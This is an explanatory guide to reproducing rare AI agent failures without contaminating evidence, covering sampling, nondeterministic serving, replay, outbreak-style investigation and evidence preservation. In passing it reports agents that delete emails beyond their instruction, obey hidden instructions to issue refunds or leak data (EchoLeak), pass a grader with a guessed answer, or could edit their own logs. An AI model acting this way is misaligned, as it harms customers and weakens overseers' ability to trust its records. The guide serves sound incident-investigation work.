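# Reproducing Rare AI Model Failures Without Contaminating the Evidence

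## Why running it again does not settle whether a failure was real

A rare stochastic failure is unwanted behaviour by an AI model that occurs in a small fraction of runs, even when the visible input is the same. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, and a run is one execution of the system, from the request to the finished answer or action. Such failures became a practical worry once companies let language models read customer records, send payments and delete files. A system that fails once in several thousand runs will look reliable to anyone who tries it out, but it may harm dozens of people over a few hundred thousand runs.

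When someone reports a rare failure, the usual first response is to try the prompt again. An engineer runs it three times, gets a good answer each time, and closes the ticket as not reproducible. In conventional software, three good runs are some evidence that the failure wasn't real, because a program mostly does the same thing with the same input. They are very weak evidence when the system is a language model, partly because of how the model generates text.

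### Sampling, temperature and seed

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks that average about four characters in English according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one by a weighted random draw, which is called sampling. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If nothing restricts the draw, the software picks C one time in ten. It then adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the software draws again, several hundred times for an answer of ordinary length. One unlikely token near the start can change the rest of the answer.

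Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likely tokens. The standard formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and A is three times as likely as C. At T = 0.5 it is nine times as likely. As T approaches 0 the most likely token is chosen every time, so a model at temperature 0 should repeat itself exactly, but often it doesn't. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0 because of how shared servers do their arithmetic. Some recent models don't let users control the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes this about GPT-5, and the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access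 to models, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores.

The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. The same seed produces the same series of draws, so if the probabilities were also the same, the text would be too. Vendors do not promise identical text, however. OpenAI offers "(mostly) deterministic" outputs to customers who fix the seed and every other setting. Microsoft warns that answers can still vary when both the seed and the vendor's configuration code match. Cohere, another model vendor, warns that an update to the model may invalidate a seed. Shah did get exact repetition from a model that ran locally, handled one request at a time and used a fixed seed, but customer-facing systems seldom run that way. A seed also helps only if the original request used one and somebody kept it.

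### Context, memory and agents

The context is all the text that the model can refer to when it produces the next token. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a "working memory", as distinct from the model's training data. It includes the user's message, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and any documents that the software has added. OpenAI warns that if a developer drops a message from the input, the model loses all knowledge of it.

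Memory here is stored outside the model. The software saves notes, customer preferences or summaries of old conversations and inserts some of them into later contexts. Two customers who type the same words can therefore send the model quite different inputs.

Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent takes actions itself. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, use "agent" to mean a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and takes its next step based on what they return. The tools might search a database, send an email or issue a refund. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the prompts, runs the tools and manages the memory. Shah describes the state behind each of an agent's decisions as the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. By the tenth step of a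 task, most of that history is tool results and the agent's own earlier outputs, and the sentence the customer typed is a small part of it.

Wang and colleagues catalogue an incident in which a user told an assistant built on OpenClaw, an agent program, only to suggest which emails to delete. When the conversation grew long, the software compacted it (replaced it with a shorter version), and the instruction was lost. The agent then deleted more than 200 emails. An investigator who pasted the user's instruction into a fresh session would undo the loss that let the failure happen.

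### An invented example: the support agent

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a customer-support agent that can look up accounts, arrange payment plans and close accounts. It handles 200,000 sessions in two weeks. Some customers who asked for a payment delay then find that their accounts have been closed. When the first complaint arrives, an engineer copies the customer's message into the live agent, which offers a later due date. The engineer tries several more times and gets the same result.

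Investigators will eventually list 40 cases in 200,000 sessions, a rate of 1 in 5,000. If a rerun carried the same risk as an average session, it would show no failure 4,999 times out of 5,000. (The risk could well be higher for a customer who asks for a delay, since many sessions will be about something else.) The engineer should therefore have expected good answers whether or not the complaint was true.

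### Three readings of a clean rerun

Perhaps the failure never happened. The customer might have closed the account by mistake, or a billing script might have closed it and the agent been blamed. Wang and colleagues checked 253 public records of agent incidents against the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Seven remained unconfirmed and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two was a headline about an AI agent deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation attributed the deletion to human error. Outright false reports were therefore uncommon in that collection, but its incidents had already been screened for inclusion, unlike complaints in a support queue.

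A second possibility is that the failure is real but rare, and the rerun happened to produce a different outcome. The best measurements of this come from common failures. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 200 difficult web tasks to three multi-agent systems and recorded 536 failures in 600 runs. When they restarted the failed tasks from the beginning at temperature 0, the same failure recurred in 68% of attempts, and it recurred three times out of three in only 41% of cases. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Since a single rerun often misses even failures this common, it is close to useless for checking one that happens once in thousands of runs.

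A model's average success rate can stay steady across runs while its results on individual items change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 did the same job three times with a success rate near 96% in each run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

A rerun may also fail to reproduce the failure because the conditions have changed. The context or memory may differ, the tools may return different data, and the vendor may have changed something the customer cannot see. Even a documented change is easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, runs at medium effort on that model but ran at high effort on its predecessor. In the support case, the agent cannot close the customer's account again because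 the first run already closed it.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they rebuilt reported incidents offline. Of their 108 rebuilds, 51 caused no harm when tested on five current models, usually with fifteen runs per rebuild across all five. Those 51 might have been rare failures or false reports. With further work, the researchers reproduced the reported harm in 39 of them. For 23, switching to an older or weaker model was enough. The other 16 needed changes to the rebuild. Three worked once the agent had more turns, and several others needed a product detail that the public report had left out. This is good evidence that a clean result often reflects the rebuild. It is weaker evidence about the original events, because a weaker model's mistake shows that the situation can go wrong but not that the original agent went wrong in that way.

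*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a genuine defect, a sampling artifact, an environmental condition or some mixture of these. Calling a failure a sampling artifact should not excuse it, because a customer whose account was closed by an unlucky draw has still lost the account.

Pasting the prompt in again can't settle which reading is correct, because each one needs a different check. The saved record of the session can show whether the agent closed the account. Many more runs from the same starting point can show whether closure is rare, and comparing the original conditions with the present ones can show what has changed.

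A rerun can also pass without correcting the original fault. Luan and colleagues describe a task to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. In the failed run, the model never obtained the weather data. In a rerun, it still lacked the data but answered 30%, acknowledging that it had relied on general historical patterns. The automatic grader accepted the answer.

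### Rerun, replay and resample

People use "running it again" for three different operations. The first, a rerun, sends the request to the live system again. The model samples every token afresh, the tools read today's data, and the harness may have been updated, so any part of the run can differ from the original. A rerun can also change the system it tests. If the support agent keeps notes on each customer, the engineer's test session adds notes that later sessions will read. This is contamination, a change that the investigation itself makes to the record, the system or the model's context, after which results are no longer evidence about the original event.

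A replay executes a recorded run again using some or all of the model outputs and tool results saved in its trace, the record of the run. The trace also contains the prompts, tool calls, settings and times. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that replays runs in two ways. In full replay, every model and tool call returns its recorded result, so no model runs. In cut-point replay, chosen steps run live and the trace supplies the rest. Full replay gave identical results in 20 repetitions, but the test used six small incidents with simulated models, so it covers the replay machinery and not the behaviour of a real vendor's model. A full replay can establish what the harness did with a given model output, but not how often the model would produce that output.

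For that, an investigator has to resample, which means drawing new model outputs from a saved state and counting how often each outcome follows. A saved state is a copy of everything the model and its tools had at one point in a run, from which the run can continue. Shah gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden order to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to pay, sends the money and then politely confirms the refund to the customer. To resample the decision, an investigator restores the state just before it, lets the unchanged model decide again, and follows each new run to its end. In the invented case, the natural place to resample is just before the agent chose to close the account.

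Luan and colleagues replayed each of their 536 failures up to the step where it had gone wrong, then let the system continue live. The same failure returned in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for full reruns. The difference was about 10 percentage points when the replay covered two or three steps and 26 points when it covered nine or more, as one would expect if much of the variation builds up over the course of a run. The steps after the replay can still vary. In one case, Wikipedia's interface answered a request normally in the original run but refused it in the repeat because of too much traffic. The model's output can vary too. In *Inquest* (2026), which describes an agent for locating faults in code, replaying a recorded run gives identical tool results, but two runs with the same seed can return different text.

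### The outline of an outbreak investigation

Epidemiologists have long had to investigate outbreaks without rerunning them, since they can't serve the same dinner to the same guests and see who falls ill. They start from the cases that have already occurred. *Lesson 6*, a training text from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sets out their established routine in thirteen steps. The table groups the main investigative steps and gives a counterpart for AI systems.

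| Step | In an outbreak | In an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Check the diagnosis, rule out laboratory error, and compare the number of cases with the number expected | Check in the traces and account records that the agent did what the complaint alleges, and compare with the usual number of such events |
| Define a case | Write down the symptoms and the limits of time, place and person, leaving out the suspected exposure | Write down the outcome, the period and the system concerned, leaving out the suspected cause |
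| Find and list cases | Ask clinics and laboratories for more cases; keep a line list with one row per patient | Search all the traces, including those without a complaint; keep a line list with one row per case |
| Describe | Sort the cases by time, place and person; divide by the population at risk | Sort by time, software version, and kind of customer or request; divide by the denominator, the number of runs in which the failure could have occurred |
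| Form hypotheses | Talk to patients, consider known sources, look at cases that do not fit | Read traces, consider recent changes, look at cases that do not fit |
| Test them | Compare patients' exposures with those of people who stayed well; look for laboratory confirmation | Compare cases with comparison runs, which come from the same traffic but lack the failure; then resample with one thing changed |

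Oregon Public Health Division (2024) warns its trainees not to mistake the effects of a more sensitive laboratory test or increased reporting for an outbreak. The support company could make the same mistake if the count of complaints jumped after it switched on a new monitor for closed accounts, or after a newspaper ran the first customer's story.

The comparison with epidemiology is imperfect. An AI investigator who has a saved state can run the model a thousand times from almost the same starting point, which an epidemiologist cannot do with a patient's illness. Without a saved state, the investigator has to use the epidemiologist's methods and learn as much as possible from the cases on the list.

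The order of the steps is flexible too. CDC lists control measures as the eleventh step but tells health departments to begin them as early as possible, even before an investigation starts if they already know what would help. The support company would therefore take the account-closing tool away from the agent, or require a person to approve each closure, on the day the first complaint looks credible. This changes the system under investigation, so the company should copy the traces, settings and memory first.

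## What differs between the original run and a rerun

A company that copies its traces, settings and memory before changing anything has saved most of what it controls. But the original run also depended on things the company doesn't control, such as how many other people were using the same server at that moment, and these may differ in a rerun. Many of these differences only affect which words the model happens to produce. The ones that change how likely the failure is matter more to an investigator, because a thousand reruns under safer conditions could all finish without failing.

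### Rounding and server load

Computers store most fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, illustrates this with a format of three digits, where 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. Because the rounding happens at every step, the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer with that format has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it loses each 4 to rounding and ends with 1,000. Working in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. (The exact answer is 1,012.)

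A language model performs billions of additions for every token, and their order depends on how busy the server is. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests together as a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine that adds four numbers for each request. When the batch holds one request, the routine splits the four numbers between two of the chip's processing units, and each unit adds a pair. When the batch holds four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers from left to right. The sum above would therefore come to 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busier one. The batch can change many times during an answer, because servers admit new requests and drop finished ones between tokens.

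The operations that a model uses to produce text add numbers in a fixed order once the batch is fixed, but an individual customer can't predict whose requests will share the batch. Engineers often blame the graphics chip (GPU) instead, because it runs thousands of calculations at once and supposedly adds the results in the order they finish. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results every time.

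These rounding differences can change the text even at temperature 0, because they can reverse the order of the two most likely tokens when their probabilities are close. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from two answers to the same question. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers differed from that word on.

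Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A model can therefore produce a rare output even at temperature 0, when no randomness has been requested.

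The effect can change final answers as well as wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server, and the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%) changed. Yuan and colleagues, in a study for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, ran each of four small models at temperature 0 in twelve set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9% across set-ups, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1%.

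Nearly all the variation disappeared when the researchers switched from BF16, a common 16-bit format that stores 1.00012 as 1, to the more precise 32-bit FP32. This is good evidence that rounding caused the variation.

It's less clear how much this matters for a rare failure. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical noise significantly shifts token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but barely changes those near 0 or 1. If the support agent closes an account because of a single token with a probability of 1 in 5,000, server load will barely alter that risk. But load could change an earlier, evenly balanced choice that leads to the closure, such as how to summarise what the customer wants. Most customer-facing systems also draw tokens at random, which by itself makes two runs differ. Rounding can prevent an exact repeat, but it is a poor explanation for a failure that never recurs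 in hundreds of reruns.

### Deterministic serving in 2026

Engineers can remove the effect of load by making each kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU) add in the same order whatever the batch size. They call this batch invariance. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. These kernels are slower because no single order is efficient on both a quiet server and a busy one. In the lab's test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 seconds after further work on one of them.

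vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, now offer this as an option. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its version was still in beta in late 2026, and operators had to switch it on. The documentation of SGLang promises "fully deterministic inference". Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked both claims by comparing the models' raw token scores bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations they tried passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four produced mismatches when the researchers changed the batch, the way the server divided up the prompt, or the use of cached results. A mismatch in the scores need not change a single word, and vLLM's list of verified models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. Still, an investigator who relies on such a mode should test it on the model in question.

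Deterministic serving is slower, which explains why few companies leave it on. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the number of tokens a server produced per second by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed determinism, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%, and suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is "largely confined to debugging and verification". Methods from later in 2026 reduce the slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and pad every batch to the same size while the model writes its answer, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant serving. Xin and colleagues fix only the few choices through which the batch affects the arithmetic. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in modes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026)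 describes a major open-weight model with built-in batch-invariant kernels and reports that they add minimal overhead.

So a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can now get repeatable output with a tolerable loss of performance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists other things the company has to keep fixed: the GPU model, the software versions, the number format of the weights and the number of GPUs that share the work. At temperatures above 0, each request also needs its own saved seed. These measures can't reproduce a failure that happened while the server was running in its ordinary mode, because the batch is gone and probably nobody recorded it.

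Customers of a hosted model have much less control, since a seed doesn't guarantee them identical text. OpenAI returns a configuration code, called a fingerprint, with each answer, and this code may change a few times a year. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI's Responses interface has no seed setting and that the Chat Completions interface marks its seed setting as deprecated.

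The temperature setting can be more misleading. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for reasoning models, so an engineer at least knows something is wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. When the author sent it the same problem twice at temperature 0, the final answers agreed but the derivations differed token by token. An engineer could set the temperature to 0 on such a model, see a good answer, and wrongly conclude that chance played no part.

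### Context and memory

A sentence copied from a complaint is only a small part of the model's input. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, also sends a file of project instructions and any open files with each message, as Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains. The copied sentence may also differ slightly from the original, and OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns that one extra space, line break or hidden character can change the output.

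Stored memories can matter much more than a stray space. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a prompt that Anthropic gives to people who want to move their memories from another assistant to Claude. It covers instructions about how to respond, personal details, projects, preferred tools and corrections the user has made to the model's behaviour. Any of these could affect a later decision. In the support case, the agent might have saved a note in March that a customer was "thinking of leaving". When that customer asked in June for more time to pay, the note would have been in the context. The engineer's test account has no such note, so the company would learn very little about that customer's session from a thousand reruns on that account.

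Documents and dates in the context can change even if nobody edits the prompt. If the agent searches a help centre before it answers, a revised article about late payments will change the context. Some services search even when the caller hasn't asked them to. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent identical requests, with no search settings, to five vendors' models and reports that one of them, Perplexity's Sonar, retrieves documents by default. Many harnesses also insert the current date. If a customer asked for an extension the day before a bill was due, a rerun a week later will make the same message appear to come from someone in arrears.

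Caches can make a rerun differ from the original run in two ways. First, a server can reuse its intermediate results for a prompt it has recently processed. This shouldn't affect the answer, but it can change the order of additions and therefore the rounding. Qin and colleagues tested two models in vLLM's default mode and found that, for each model, only 3 of 14 comparisons between a cached and an uncached prompt matched bit for bit. These differences are usually harmless. Second, and more seriously, a harness can change the context itself because a cache has expired, as happened with one of the bugs in Claude Code.

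Part of the context may also be unreadable to the company that sends it. Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, and an agent's earlier thoughts normally stay in the history for later turns. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that, in the session logs Claude Code had saved on disk, the entries for the model's reasoning held a 600-character encrypted signature and no text. Anthropic keeps the key, and its interface returns only a summary of the reasoning unless the customer has an enterprise agreement. An investigator with a complete local log may therefore still not know what the model's reasoning was when it acted.

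### Tools and outside data

Tools in a rerun return current data, which may differ from the data that led to the original failure. Suppose a faulty import marked a customer's account as inactive for two days, which gave the original agent a reason to close it. Someone has since corrected the record, so the agent in the rerun sees an active customer who wants more time to pay, and it arranges a later date. Both agents responded sensibly to what they read, but investigators who look only at the two outputs will probably attribute the difference to chance.

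The tools change too. A new version may return fields in a different order, time out more often, or have a reworded description, which is part of the model's context. If another company runs the tool, it can make these changes without notice.

Investigators can hold outside data fixed by putting a proxy between the agent and the network. Microsoft (2026) describes one that intercepts requests to chosen web addresses and returns saved pages. It can do the same for tools that use MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to outside services. The agent uses the same addresses as before, so it needs no changes. But this works only if someone saved the responses from the original run, and if the model looks up something new in the rerun, there will be no saved response to return.

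### Vendor state

Vendor state is everything on the model provider's side that can affect an answer and that the customer cannot see or hold constant, including weights, routing, hidden prompts and experiments. The model name reveals little about this state. In the lottery-number study, each vendor returned the same model name for all 200 calls, but the study recorded the default temperature and other sampling settings as unknown because the vendors didn't disclose them.

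A vendor can also change a model's output without changing the model's name. According to a 3 November 2026 note in Anthropic's *Release notes*, text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark on certain platforms. Text watermarks generally bias the choice of tokens in a pattern that software can detect later. Output from one of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, might not carry the watermark if the request sets its own temperature. An engineer who changed the temperature to study a failure could therefore also turn off the watermark.

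A setting can stay the same and still have different effects. In April 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied to a user's complaint on Hacker News under the name bcherny. Anthropic's telemetry confirmed that the user's sessions were set to high effort on every request, but the model adjusted how much it reasoned on each turn. It had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny based this tentative diagnosis on five transcripts. The difference was visible in the vendor's data, but a customer checking only their own settings would have seen no change.

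Routing adds another uncertainty. Reddit users reported that Claude Code was handing some tasks to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. They could see this only in verbose logs. When the vendor supplies the harness as well as the model, the harness can also change between runs. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* went from version 2.1.116 on 20 April 2026 to 2.1.277 by 18 September, about one version number a day.

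### The Claude Code investigation of April 2026

For about six weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse, though they described the problem in widely different ways. Some suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to save computing power. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported the company's reply that it had adjusted the default level of reasoning, but not because it was short of computing power. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, which affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API that other businesses use to build their own systems.

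Anthropic made the earliest change on 4 March, when it lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, the model was only slightly less capable at medium effort and much faster. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices about the setting, but most people left it at medium, and the company restored the old default on 7 April.

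On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to save time and money in sessions left idle. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. The server caches these long prompts but discards them after a period of inactivity. After more than an hour idle, a session's cache would be empty anyway, so the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then carry on as usual.

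The bug deleted the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, because each request made the server keep only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent also lost the reasoning behind its current step. It kept working, with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also caused requests to keep missing the cache, which Anthropic thinks explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. The company fixed the bug on 10 April.

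The last change was a system prompt instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in the final response. Anthropic added it on 16 April along with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, after several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

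From 26 March to 7 April, a session could have both the lower effort and the idle bug. Between 10 and 16 April, users who had installed the repaired version had none of the three problems. Someone who reran on 12 April a task that had failed on 30 March would have been testing a different product, so a good result would not have been evidence against the complaint.

Anthropic's own staff also had trouble reproducing the problems. At first, neither their everyday use of Claude Code nor their standard tests showed the faults, and the early complaints looked much like the normal variation in user feedback. The idle bug was especially hard to find because it appeared only after a session had sat unused for over an hour, so an engineer who opened a new session and pasted in a user's prompt could not trigger it. Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder to reproduce: an experiment with message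 queuing that ran only on the company's internal servers, and a change in how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. As a result, staff missed the bug even when they tested the version that customers were using. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The faulty code had gone through human and automated review and passed all the usual tests. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the code and the related repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

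All of this is the vendor's account of its own mistakes, and outsiders can check only parts of it. The best outside evidence in InfoQ's report is an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's explanation doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but it is consistent with these symptoms. Because Laurenzo used saved records, the audit didn't require making any session fail again. Weaker evidence comes from a Reddit user who said that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user improved the output with a script, but the script also countered several other instructions, so its success doesn't show which of them had caused the problem.

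Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version and that it will introduce riskier changes gradually. Gradual release should limit the harm from a bad change, but for some days two customers with the same model name and settings may be using different systems. An engineer's rerun may therefore use a different system from the one that produced the failure.

### Who can see and control each difference

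| Source of difference | Who can see it | Who can hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of tokens | Whoever set and saved a seed; otherwise nobody | The operator of the servers, with a seed and deterministic serving; a customer of a hosted model only in part |
| Batch size and order of additions | The operator of the servers, if it logs them | The operator, with a tested deterministic mode |
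| GPU type, software versions and number format | The operator; some customers get a fingerprint | The operator |
| Messages, system prompt and tool descriptions | The company, if its harness saves the full request; the vendor, for any prompt it adds | The company, for the parts it writes |
| The model's earlier reasoning | The vendor; the customer may get only a summary or encrypted text | The company can keep the saved blocks in the history, but only if the harness and the vendor's settings preserve them |
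| Stored memories | Whoever runs the memory system | The same party, by restoring a dated copy |
| Retrieved documents and the date | The company, if the trace includes the inserted text | The company, by supplying the saved text; only the vendor for its built-in search |
| Tool results and outside data | The company, for calls in the trace; the owner of the outside system, for the rest | The company, with saved responses or a test copy of the system |
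| Default settings | The vendor, and customers where the vendor documents them | The company, for settings that the vendor lets it choose; otherwise the vendor |
| Routing and hidden prompts | The vendor; customers sometimes get hints from detailed logs | The vendor |
| Experiments and gradual releases | The vendor | The vendor |

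## Saving the evidence before testing anything

Most of the conditions behind a failed run leave some record, but the records last for different lengths of time. An open session may disappear within minutes and a vendor's copy of a request within a month, while a list of software changes may stay online for years. Investigators of computer crime therefore collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. The same order suits an AI failure. Nobody should retry the prompt, question the agent or repair the fault until the evidence has been copied, unless waiting would let more people come to harm.

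### What to copy first

If the failed session is still open, the investigator should save it first. It holds the context the model would receive next, any summaries that have replaced older messages, and the agent's working files. Some of this exists only while the program runs, so the investigator should pause and export the session before closing anything. Saving the agent's memory is just as urgent because later sessions can rewrite it. In the invented support case, the customer's session ended long ago, but the notes about that customer may change the next time the customer writes in. If all customers share one memory store, any of the roughly 14,000 sessions each day could change it.

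The next thing to save is the state of the tools and databases the agent used. The accounts database shows what the agent read and what it changed. Staff should reopen a wrongly closed account at once, but doing so may overwrite the fields that show when and how it closed. Copying the record first takes seconds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. The earliest of these usually survives only in a backup, which most companies overwrite on a schedule.

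The third thing to save is the exact request and response. The request is everything the harness sent to the vendor, including the system prompt, tool descriptions, memories and documents. The response includes any tool calls and any encrypted reasoning that the company cannot read. A screenshot of the chat shows very little of this. If the harness retried after a timeout, the investigator needs both attempts, since the answer the customer saw may have come from either.

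The next items to save are the model name, temperature, effort, seed and configuration fingerprint, and the versions of the harness, prompt and tools. If the request left out a setting, the record should mark it as omitted. Filling in today's default would be a guess, because vendors change their defaults.

The investigator should then collect the vendor's request numbers, which let the vendor find its own records. Ezell and colleagues write that OpenAI, for example, can locate a conversation's logs from the identifier in a user's complaint. The vendor may not keep these records for long. In 2025, according to the same paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. A company should therefore send its vendor the numbers within days and ask it to preserve the records.

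Change logs, including the company's own release records and the vendor's public notes, can usually be saved last. Web pages get edited, though, so a dated copy is safer than a link. A prompt that somebody changed in a web console may have no history.

Investigators need to save more than the sessions that drew complaints, because they will also need comparison runs and the total number of sessions. Storage is rarely a problem for a text-based agent, since 200,000 traces at 100 kilobytes each take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The bigger danger is that traces will be deleted before anyone saves them. If the company deletes traces after 30 days and the first complaint arrives on day 25, the investigators have five days before the earliest sessions start to disappear. After that, they lose about 14,000 sessions and, on average, three of the 40 cases for each day they delay.

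### What the published frameworks ask for

Ezell and colleagues sort the information investigators need into three categories. Within each, they separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Category | Put in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that contain no sensitive data | All inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, including written reasoning, with times and session identifiers |
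| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and settings such as temperature and seed | Design and training documents, a change log for each version, and a secure way to run the same version again |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, possible actions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do with the tool, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

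Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need to save evidence first with EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway. Those two faults might need different repairs, and the logs and the model's written reasoning could help to distinguish them.

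Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, extend the list with advice from 23 experts. Their September paper is about agents that an attacker has compromised, but much of it also applies to accidental failures. They add every memory read and write, and the messages agents send one another. They also want a record of delegation that shows which person or agent started the task and whose permissions each later step used. Investigators should know the system's trust boundaries, meaning which components it treats as trustworthy.

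The paper also distinguishes what an agent could do from what it did. An agent may have twenty tools but use only two, or it may have permission to act alone in a session where a person approved each step. In the support case, if the log shows only "account closed", a reader can't tell whether the agent acted alone or an employee clicked "approve".

Both lists rest on argument and expert opinion. Neither paper tests whether investigators who have the extra fields find causes that others miss, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which fields should be mandatory. Their argument that companies have to arrange the recording in advance is stronger, because a harmful instruction may be in the context only briefly, and if nothing saved the context then, investigators cannot recover it later.

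### Read-only copies, hashes and a custody log

Forensic examiners leave the original alone. They make a copy that nobody can change, then run their searches and tests on a second copy. Agent sessions need the same care because just opening an old one in the harness can alter it. For example, the software may shorten the history or save a new memory. The working copy therefore belongs in a separate environment with no connection to the live memory or tools, where investigators can later replay the run from its saved state.

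A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets investigators check that a copy hasn't changed. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code, and altering a single comma in the file produces a completely different one. The investigator calculates the hash when making the copy and again before each use. If the codes match, the file hasn't changed since the first calculation. The hashes should be stored away from the files so that nobody can quietly replace both. However, a hash can't show that the file was accurate to begin with. If an agent had permission to edit its own log and did so before anyone copied it, the altered log will pass every later check.

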